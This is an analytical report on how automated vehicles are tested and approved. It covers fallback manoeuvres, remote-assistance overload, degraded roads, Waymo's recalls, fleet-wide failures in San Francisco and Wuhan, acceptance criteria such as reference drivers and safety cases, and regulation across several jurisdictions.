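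The European Commission added failure tests for automated valet parking in March 2026. Testers cover a sensor, cut a sensor's data connection, interrupt the wireless link, disable a system in the vehicle and cause a fault in the car park's own equipment. Most of these failures are easy to detect. Such tests may be enough at parking speeds, where a car that detects a fault can stop within a few metres, but they would be a poor model for testing on faster roads.

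### Whether a stopped car is safe

The MRM ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC), but whether stopping really reduces the risk depends on where the car is.

Suppose one of a self-driving car's two computers fails on a motorway, one kilometre before a lay-by. At 20 metres per second, the car would reach the lay-by in 50 seconds. If the remaining computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the probability that it fails on the way is about 1.4 in a million. The risk of a serious rear-end crash if the car stops in its lane is surely higher, so it should drive on to the lay-by. But if the first computer failed because the cooling system broke, the second may last only seconds, and the car should stop at once. The right response depends on a correct diagnosis, so a test that checks only whether the car stopped is inadequate.

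A car travelling at 15 metres per second detects a fault 20 metres before a railway crossing. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 28 metres to stop and ends up on the track. Even at 6 metres per second squared, it would stop on the track if braking began half a second late. If the crossing is 10 metres long and the car 5, driving on would clear it in 2.3 seconds, provided that there is room on the other side. The system must therefore identify the crossing before the fault occurs and keep enough sensing and computing power to get across. If the car does get stuck, it must quickly contact someone who can stop the trains.

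The European Commission requires the car to aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) after a crash, and not to resume normal driving until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. Pulling over is normally sensible, but it can seriously injure someone trapped under the car, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. It would be safer to stop immediately and move only after establishing that nobody is trapped. The crash may also have damaged the sensors needed to check this, so testers should include a sensor fault in collision tests.

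An operator could record all three stops as successes. UN drafters call the final state a "mitigated risk condition". UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment to the global technical regulation, also refers to 4 metres per second squared. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft reporting rules from April, noted that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define an unsafe place.

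A stop can also become more dangerous with time. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A falling battery is one of the easiest failures to predict, but predicting it helps little when the car can't get out of the jam. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that, after robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas will require emergency response plans. A test of the fallback should therefore continue after the car has stopped and measure how long it takes someone to move it.

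### When remote help is overloaded or cut off

When a car stops in a bad place, remote staff can often get it moving again. In the EU they are not allowed to drive it, but they may confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, or ask it to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. The automated driving system (ADS) remains responsible for the driving, which protects people if the video is delayed. In a two-second delay, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves 10 metres, but the car's own sensors should detect her even if the remote worker has not seen her.

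Remote help is a weak fallback if many cars need it at once. In an illustrative fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends a request for help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. This keeps about seven people busy, so a staff of ten should normally be enough. If 500 cars send requests at the same moment, those ten people need 100 minutes to handle them all. A power cut that turns off traffic signals across a city, as in San Francisco in December 2025, could cause such a surge. Developers can rehearse it by sending hundreds of simulated requests to the real staff.

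A lost connection is worse, because no number of remote staff can help a vehicle they can't reach. The European Commission requires manufacturers that rely on remote capabilities to include failures of those capabilities in the test scenarios. Authorities must check cases such as a lost connection or an absent remote operator.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, dozens of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu says that at least 100 cars stopped, some on elevated roads, and that police reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reported several rear-end crashes and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, unable to get effective help through the emergency button or the screen phone. It attributes the event to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were.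 That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", and by September Baidu had resumed service in some outer districts but still had not published the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the lost connection was the cause, an ordinary track test could easily have missed the danger. A single car that loses its link and stops blocks one lane, and the tester may well record a successful MRM. It becomes dangerous when a hundred cars stop at once on the city's ring roads. Redundant computers inside each car don't prevent this if all the cars depend on one cloud service. To find the problem, a developer would have to simulate the whole fleet losing the service, with the cars distributed as they would be on a busy evening.

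China's draft mandatory safety standard, completed in June, requires each car's onboard system to respond reasonably by itself when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网科技 reported. A car can stop in a traffic lane without a connection, so the rule's effect will depend on whether the authorities accept that as a reasonable response.

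## Testing on degraded roads and with broken infrastructure

A car whose sensors, computers and connection all work can still make mistakes because the road has changed or roadside equipment has failed. Lane markings wear away or contradict each other, potholes open, floods cover the road or wash it out, signals lose power, maps go out of date, and police officers or road workers direct traffic by hand. The sensors can detect most of these conditions, unlike things hidden by darkness or fog, but the car makes mistakes because its software misjudges what the conditions mean.

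### Objects in plain view

| Condition | What the sensors can detect | What the software has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new lane markings | Two sets of lines | Which set applies |
| Roadworks | Cones with gaps between them | That the whole lane behind the cones is off limits |
| Pothole or debris | A dark patch or a small object | Whether to drive over it, steer round it or stop |
| Flooded or washed-out road | A flat, shiny surface | How deep the water is, and whether there is still a road under it |
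| Dark traffic signal | A signal with no lamp lit | Whether the power is off or the lamp is just hard to see, and who goes first |
| Outdated map | A road that differs from the map | Whether the map or the sensors are wrong |
| Police officer or worker | A person moving an arm | Whether the person has authority, and which driver the gesture is for |

Planning software that looks only for free space may treat the gap between two cones 15 metres apart as a way through, because a car fits easily. Debris can be just as misleading, since a lit firework can be the same size as a harmless empty cardboard tube. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that a Waymo car drove over a lit firework and caught fire during the Fourth of July holiday.

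The depth of a flood is hard to judge by sight, because muddy water looks much the same at 10 centimetres as at 60. Depth matters because a car can float. For example, a car that weighs 2,200 kilograms and has a flat, watertight underside of 8 square metres floats once the water rises 28 centimetres above that underside. The software could estimate the depth by comparing the edge of the water with the road heights on its map, but that works only if the flood has not carried the road away.

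Police can also change the rules without putting up a sign. In a "traffic break", California Highway Patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a Waymo car tried to get past one in November 2026 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of traffic breaks when he first met one, but slowed down because the officer's swerving and lights made it obvious that he should. He argues that driving is social behaviour, and that developers will have to solve such cases as they come. That seems too fatalistic for traffic breaks, which are a routine police procedure. A developer who asked the Highway Patrol how it controls traffic could have put them on the test list.

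Gates and chains are partly an exception because they can be hard to detect. At 30 metres, lidar scan lines spaced 0.1 degrees apart are about 5 centimetres apart, so a taut chain 1 centimetre thick can lie between two of them.

### Staging a changed road

On a closed track, testers can lay out a lane closure with real cones, temporary signs and half-removed markings, then disturb the layout as wind and careless drivers would. Removing any two cones from a row of ten gives 45 layouts, and removing any three gives another 120. Testers can run all of these in a simulator and then stage the worst few on the track.

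Tests of hand signals need to continue after the gesture ends. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's recalls followed a collision in which the car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer. A 12-metre bus passing at 5 metres per second hides a person for about 2.4 seconds, and a bus in a traffic jam may do so for minutes. If the software discards a "stop" signal after two seconds, the car may set off too early, but if it keeps the signal indefinitely, the car will still be waiting after the officer has left. Testers therefore have to vary how long the officer is out of sight, and include runs in which the officer does not come back.

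Developers can also search driving logs for roads that have changed. The tracks of human drivers are especially useful for this. If 50 drivers in a row cross what the map shows as a solid line, someone has probably moved the lane.

### When the map and the sensors disagree

Altering the map is one of the easiest tests to run. The tester runs the software on a real recording but gives it a map with a lane shifted by 1.5 metres, a closure deleted or a signal that no longer exists. Because the sensor data are real, the tester doesn't have to simulate camera images to check whether the software detects the mismatch. Testing how the car then responds requires a closed-loop simulation or a track.

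The driving software cannot always follow the map or always follow the perception software. In an invented example, one road section in 1,000 has a closure that is missing from the map, and the perception software detects 95% of closures. Over a million sections, it detects 950 of the 1,000 closures. If it also reports a closure on one open section in 10,000, it produces about 100 false reports, and 90% of all its reports are correct. If it reports a closure on one open section in 100, it produces about 10,000 false reports, and only 9% of all its reports are correct. In the second case, developers will be tempted to let the map overrule the perception software, and the car will then drive into some real roadworks.

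If there is advance notice of planned work on a section of road, the car should stay out even when its software detects no closure. Suppose a notice is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 sections with a notice, 900 are closed, and the software misses 45 of those closures. It also detects nothing on the 100 open sections, so when it detects nothing, there is still a 31% chance (45 out of 145) that the road is closed.

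A good test programme includes sections where only the map is wrong, where only the sensors are wrong, where both are wrong, and where both are right. A car that always relies on its sensors over its map will do well when only the map is wrong and badly when only the sensors are. Testers should also record whether the car slows down while its map and sensors disagree, since it can correct a mistake more safely at low speed.

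### What the recalls describe

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving system has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. No car need go back to a garage, because an operator that owns its fleet can update the software or restrict where the cars drive. Five Waymo recalls of 2025 and 2026 concern barriers, floods, roadworks and hand signals:

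| Date of filing | Condition | Vehicles | Reported events | Stated defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | The way the software detected the barrier or responded to it | New software, in all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| 6 May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speeds | 3,791 | One car in flood water | The car may slow but not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending at filing |
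| 2 July 2026 | Freeway roadworks | 3,871 | 13 entries into roadworks, among other events | The software put other hazards first or did not recognise the roadworks | New software, in all cars by 29 June |
| 19 November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | In unusual circumstances, the car may enter a closed lane and continue | No freeway driving; software remedy pending |
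| 19 November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | A collision | Inadequate response to manual commands | New software, in all cars by 6 November |

All five concern Waymo, but it has driven far more driverless miles than its American competitors, so the list is not evidence that they would do better. Waymo gave no cause in the cause field of the first three reports, so the defects it described are the closest substitute.

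The flood recall is the clearest case of a car detecting a hazard without treating it as a reason to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car would have passed a test that measured only detection distance. Waymo restricted operations the same day, using weather controls and map changes. SFist (2026) reported that a month later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and trouble with cars entering flooded areas. Keeping cars away from floods is sensible, but it requires predicting where flooding will occur.

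Waymo had fixed how its software handled gates and chains before it filed the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that the regulator had asked about and nine more that Waymo supplied, the last on 11 December 2024, while the new software was still reaching the fleet. A recall can therefore be filed months after the danger it describes.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks six times in April, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events. In June it installed software that recognises roadworks better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in a work zone. It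 also improved its information about planned closures, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

Rivers reports eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three of Waymo's cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that California barred the company's cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions". Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

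Checking the next fix through ordinary driving would be slow. In February, Waymo (2026) reported driving over four million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would have covered about 21 million miles in the 37 days to 6 November, or one closed-lane event per 2.6 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a new release improves on that rate would take nearly 8 million miles without an event, and more in practice because the fleet has grown. Staged closures are quicker, if testers vary the layouts well beyond those that have already caused trouble.

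### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Traffic signals went dark across major routes, and police had to direct traffic by hand.

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In uncertain cases, a car may also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

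The figure of 7,000 crossings is hard to judge without the number of failures. The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages across the city. Some may not have been at dark signals, but the total is far too high to be a few isolated cases. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. At a city hearing in March, an emergency official testified that dispatchers had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

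Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Returning them was difficult where some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet and society at Stanford University, points out that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car independently.

A simple queue model shows how the response could fail so suddenly. In this example, 800 cars are driving in the part of a city without power, each reaching a dark signal every five minutes, and 30 remote workers each need two minutes per request. If a car asks for help at 5% of signals, the staff keep up, and about 16 cars are waiting for an answer at any time. If it asks at 15%, the staff can't keep up, and the queue grows until about 300 cars are stopped, each for 20 minutes. Tripling the share of signals at which cars ask for help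 multiplies the number of stopped cars by almost 20, not counting the cars stuck behind them.

Waymo's real staffing was on a similar scale, with about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. In the imaginary city, doubling the staff to 60 would reduce the number of stopped cars from 300 to about 45. Cutting the requests back to 5% would reduce it to 16 with no extra staff.

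Waymo mainly chose to cut the requests. It began giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively, and promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training of first responders. The software change is reasonable, but it removes a human check and creates a new case to test. At the edge of a blacked-out area, low sun may wash out the red light of a signal that still works. A car that has received information about the power cut might mistake the signal for a dark one, stop, and then drive through the red light.

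Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car does seem to have done roughly what its designers intended, but how often a car requests help is also a software setting, and Waymo changed it.

### Testing a fleet

Cars in a fleet can fail together because they share software or because they compete for the same resources, and the two causes call for different tests. In the May roadworks, seven cars with the same software made much the same mistake, which testers could have found with one car and the right layout of cones. In the power cut, the cars were competing for the same remote staff and road space. If testers had sent one car to one dark signal, remote staff would have answered promptly and the car would have crossed safely. Repeating that test 7,000 times, one car at a time, would have given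 the same result.

A fleet-level test would put hundreds of simulated cars into a model of the city, alongside human-driven traffic, and switch off a third of the signals. The main question is how the queue of requests for remote help behaves, so the simulator would not need realistic camera images. It would need to let stopped cars block each other and to base the frequency of requests on real encounters with dark signals. The requests should go to the real remote staff, with the same number on duty as on a Saturday, while other testers call the emergency hotline. The developer would then raise the number of cars and the rate of requests until the system failed. Useful measures include the longest time a car blocks an intersection, the delay to a fire engine, and how long the backlog takes to clear. A smaller drill with real cars could check the simulator's estimates of how quickly staff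 can move them.

California has since introduced rules that apply to whole fleets. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the rules of 28 April the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. Companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and officials can require them to direct a fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The 53-minute wait was more than 100 times the new 30-second limit. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also set standards for remote staff and stricter readiness criteria for permits.

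These requirements cover performance during a real event. Neither account mentions a compulsory rehearsal with a whole fleet, although the readiness criteria could allow for one. In the EU, a tester can do the required checks for a lost connection or an absent remote operator with a single car. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it can damage roads and cut off the phone network as well as the power, leaving the cars without the remote staff they had in December.

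## What counts as safe enough to deploy

No car on an open road is free of risk, so deciding whether test results are good enough to take the driver out of the car requires an acceptance criterion. *ISO 34502* allows two kinds, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. A developer can limit how often the car may behave dangerously, or require it to do at least as well in given scenarios as a reference driver, a model of a careful and competent human. Regulators increasingly ask developers to meet a broader standard, the "absence of unreasonable risk", and to show with a safety case that they have met it.

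### A limit on the rate of harm

The EU's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours is a criterion of this kind. Another is the "positive risk balance", which usually means that the cars do less harm overall than the human driving they replace. *Risk Management Core* (2023) lists it among the criteria that are still difficult to define.

A rate of deaths and injuries is the only criterion the public can use to estimate how many people self-driving vehicles will hurt or kill. It counts a death from a software error the same as a death from slow braking, and regulators can use it to compare companies with quite different sensors. But a test fleet cannot demonstrate a low enough death rate before release, because it would have to drive too far.

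Even with unlimited test mileage, a drop in total deaths can hide a higher risk to some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but twice as many pedestrians would die, most of whom never chose to use the service.

Whether a car counts as safe enough also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. If drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles and cause 30% of the deaths, sober drivers cause 0.70/0.98, or 71%, as many deaths per mile as the average for all drivers. A car that only matches that average would cause 40% more deaths per mile than sober drivers do.

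The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations" within the ODD. On a natural reading, this means comparing a driverless bus with manually driven buses, and a service that runs on rainy nights with human driving on rainy nights. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that UN Regulation 157 has no such reference to the ODD. The EU definition still concerns the overall level of risk, so it does not clearly rule out the trade between occupants and pedestrians.

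### A reference driver in each scenario

The UN forum WP.29 adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, in June 2020. According to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), the regulation originally covered only motorway driving below 60 km/h, without lane changes. The lane-keeping system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes how the regulation uses simulations of a "skilled and attentive human driver" to decide which collisions are preventable in three types of scenario: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead cuts out and exposes a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes.

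One of the regulation's driver models takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, then builds up to 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds. With a van cutting in at a closing speed v, a driver with these delays needs a gap of about

d = v²/(2 × 7.6) + v × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.6/2)

from the moment the van's drift becomes noticeable. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, that is 42 metres. If the van starts across 35 metres ahead, the driver cannot avoid it, and the regulation does not blame the car for failing to.

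Another model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a defensive driver who brakes early and gently when there may be danger ahead. This driver avoids some collisions that the other does not, so a car judged against the Fuzzy Safety Model has to avoid more collisions. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that the choice of scenario parameters also affects the result, and that the size of the effect depends on the driver model and the test criteria.

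The great advantage of a reference driver is that developers can use it to judge a single event before anyone has been hurt. People judge each other in a similar way after a crash, by asking whether a careful driver would have avoided it. A developer can apply this test even to an event that happens once in ten million miles, without needing to know that rate.

However, the reference-driver standard can be too lenient in the conditions where people drive badly. Suppose a careful person with dipped headlights notices the woman in the dark coat from 30 metres away on the wet road. At 20 metres per second, that person travels 23 metres before the brakes act and hits her at more than 60 km/h. A driverless car that did the same would match the reference driver, even if its lidar could have detected her from 56 metres away, in time for the car to stop.

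A careful driver would arguably be going slower. With the same delay of 1.15 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a driver who can see 30 metres has to keep to about 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h) to be able to stop in that distance. A model of reactions leaves out this choice of speed because it takes the speed at the start of the conflict as given. In darkness and fog, what the reference driver does before the emergency matters more than the reaction time, so a criterion for these conditions has to include the choice of speed.

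### Waymo's NIEON model

Waymo's reference driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time is based on data from human drivers who were looking at the road, and depends on how quickly the surprise develops. The modelled driver reacts sooner to a pedestrian who darts out, which is obvious almost at once, than to a van that drifts across for two seconds. Kusano and colleagues then have it try braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best outcome. They acknowledge that no human drives like this, because everyone looks away sometimes and nobody can try all three manoeuvres before choosing one.

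Waymo's collision avoidance tests simulate emergencies created by other road users, often using sensor data that Waymo recorded on a track. Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and by who is involved. In each group, its system must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. An event counts as serious if the estimated probability of a serious injury reaches 5% in a crash between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, or 1.5% for a child on foot. Waymo also gives NIEON faster responses in the tests with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests harder to pass.

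This is a demanding standard for ordinary emergencies, but the tests do not include sensor failures or conflicts that the car itself starts, which Waymo examines by other methods. The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they occur, so the score is not a crash rate. The groups can hide a weakness in bad conditions, because Waymo considers lighting when it writes scenarios but does not use it to define the groups. Suppose that in a group of 100 pedestrian crossings, Waymo's system avoids 12 collisions that NIEON does not, and NIEON avoids 8 that the system does not. The system passes even if all 8 of those collisions happen on unlit roads in the rain.

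The model grew out of an earlier Waymo project that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, the company left out crashes that did not match situations its cars would face. It then replaced the human drivers with its software in simulation, one driver at a time. Waymo reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it prevented the crash in 82% of simulations and made it less severe in another 10%.

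When Waymo's software replaced the initiator in reconstructed fatal crashes, it avoided all of them, largely because it does not run red lights or drive drunk, so the results for the responder are more informative. To judge those results, Waymo compared its software with NIEON, a model of a good human driver. In the responder's place, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk, and Waymo's software prevented more.

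The fleet now has a record on real roads to compare with those simulations. Quartz (2026) reported that pedestrian injury crashes were 93% less frequent than with human drivers over 220 million miles through March, and the later figures for serious injuries are similar. The road data support the simulations' broad prediction that the software would prevent most serious crashes of the usual kinds. They cannot confirm the detailed results, because the simulations covered different crashes, and they provide very little evidence about rainy nights.

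### A safety case for night driving in rain

A safety case covers what the other two criteria leave out, including failed sensors, remote staff, outdated maps and hazards that nobody has thought of. It breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A good case also includes the evidence against it. With invented figures, a small part of one might look like this:

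| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On unlit roads, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, the car can drive at up to 18 metres per second (65 km/h) without unreasonable risk to pedestrians |
| Argument | The car reliably detects an adult from 45 metres, and from that speed it needs 45 metres to stop on a wet road; if the rain gets heavier, it notices and slows down |
| Evidence | Track tests with a dummy in a dark coat; braking tests on wet asphalt; 30,000 simulated crossings without a death; tests of the rain monitor |
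| Counter-evidence | In one of 200 real encounters, headlights reflecting off the road delayed detection until 35 metres, and the safety driver braked |

Given the counter-evidence, the claim does not hold as stated. If the car brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared after half a second, it is still travelling at 34 km/h when it hits a pedestrian who was 35 metres ahead. With one such event in 200 encounters, the true frequency could plausibly be as high as one in 42 (the upper 95% limit), so the developer would not be justified in treating the event as a one-off.

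A better response is to narrow the claim to lower speeds. From 15 metres per second, the car stops in 32.5 metres, so a lower speed limit would have been enough in that encounter. The developer then has to look for reflections that delay detection even further, because the first one noticed may not be the worst. If the search finds none, the revised claim is better supported than the original was.

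*UL 4600*, a voluntary standard that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out how to build and assess such a case for a vehicle without a human driver. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists subjects the case must cover and mistakes to avoid, and requires an independent assessment. It also calls for indicators that show, once the car is in service, whether a claim is false. For the rainy crossing, a developer could track how often the car first detects a pedestrian from less than 45 metres away. The standard does not prescribe a set of road tests or a maximum death rate.

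This freedom is both the main attraction and the main weakness of a safety case. A developer can address a hazard that no regulator has thought to test, such as a city-wide loss of remote help. But "unreasonable" has no fixed meaning, and the people writing the safety case usually want the car to be released. Readers can also check whether the evidence supports each claim much more easily than they can spot a hazard the writers left out.

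### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. The company uses twelve criteria of its own, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They combine rates, reference drivers and judgement. Four of them bear most directly on rare conditions:

- Collision avoidance testing compares the software with NIEON.
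- Predicted collision risk compares expected crashes per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. The estimate includes real collisions and simulations of what would have happened in near misses.
- Impeded progress sets target rates for improper stops and for cars that staff have to retrieve, with attention to fast roads and delays to other traffic.
- The high-severity assessment checks how many foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury the tests cover, how the software does in them, and how fast new ones are still turning up.

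Other criteria cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine all the risks into a single number, so people at Waymo have to weigh the results together. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the decision. The company repeats the review before any major change, such as a new vehicle or an expansion into a new area.

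Waymo says no other company had published this much about its process, and the list is useful because it shows what a serious review has to include. But Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, so an outsider cannot tell whether the review is strict or lenient. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That is a fair point about a common standard, but it does not explain why Waymo could not publish the targets it already uses.

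Waymo had a criterion for improper stops months before its cars came to a halt across San Francisco during a power cut. Perhaps the targets did not cover a blackout of that size, or perhaps they did and the prediction was wrong. The published criteria do not help determine which.

### Who has to be convinced

Waymo's board can approve a release within the company. Whether anyone outside has to agree depends on the country:

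| Place | Decision before driverless use | Standard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | An authority approves the vehicle type | No more overall risk than comparable manual driving | In force, with a limit on numbers for most uses |
| United States (federal) | None specific to automated driving; the maker certifies its own vehicle | General vehicle safety standards | No federal safety standard for an ADS |
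| California | The state grants a permit for each stage | No "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define | Adopted on 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| Great Britain | The government authorises the vehicle | Careful and competent human drivers | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| China | The industry ministry admits vehicle models to pilots; cities permit robotaxi services | Pilot conditions, with a mandatory national standard in preparation | Pilots and local services |

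In the EU, a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a fully automated type each year. This limits how many cars a mistake can affect while authorities gain experience, but it also restricts the size of services. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 cars, about three years of registrations for a single type under the EU limit. In March 2026, the European Commission lifted the limit for automated valet parking only. For those systems, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may demand extra scenarios. Type approval does not settle where the cars may drive, since member states keep the right to regulate traffic and local transport services.

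American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be specific and objective. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this with the flexible safety-case approach. A requirement that a safety argument be convincing is harder to fit into the American system than a minimum headlight brightness. NHTSA invites companies to publish safety self-assessments but doesn't approve or comment on them, and the law firm Covington says they tend to be high-level descriptions. The federal government therefore acts mainly after release, through investigations and recalls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules with a federal framework.

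California requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to deploy. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. These distances are far too short to demonstrate safety. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a light vehicle would average 0.19 crashes over the 100,000 miles of both phases. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 15% chance of finishing both phases without a crash. If heavy rain at night made up 1% of the driving, the car would cover only 1,000 miles in it.

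The decision to allow deployment therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which California now requires for a permit. It must cover at least 14 areas, including hardware, software and operations. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates its substance and can use outside technical help. According to Covington, commenters objected that this goes further than industry definitions such as the one in *UL 4600*, and the DMV rejected the objection. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in, so it can restrict part of a service without banning all of it. In November, for example, it banned Waymo from driving on freeways, but the company's city service kept running.

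Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles. These must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles. The "careful and competent" standard is deliberately higher than average human driving, which includes driving while tired or drunk. A company that obtains authorisation becomes responsible for how the car drives. The government has postponed the scheme's planned start from 2026 to late 2027, so nobody yet knows what evidence will satisfy the authorities.

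In China, the industry ministry and three other ministries opened a national pilot in November 2023. Carmakers apply jointly with an operator and a city, and the industry ministry approved the first two models, both Level 3 cars, in December 2025. Robotaxi companies such as Baidu need permission from each city, which usually lets them advance in stages from supervised tests to paid driverless rides. In January, China's representative told the UN working party GRVA that the country's forthcoming national regulation builds on the draft UN text and adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is presumably the mandatory safety standard whose draft was complete by June. If the added provisions include fixed tests, China will have a stricter version of the UN approach. After the Wuhan stoppage, a test with a whole fleet offline would be an obvious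 one to include.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the same set of requirements in two votes, as Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement and as Regulation 185 under a 1958 agreement. Members of the 1998 agreement include the United States, China and Canada, while the EU, Japan and Britain belong to the 1958 agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that all the major car markets supported the votes.

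The two texts have very different legal effects. A global technical regulation does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of it, and to give a written reason if it decides it cannot. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, though the text may influence them. Regulation 185 is stronger, because countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals.

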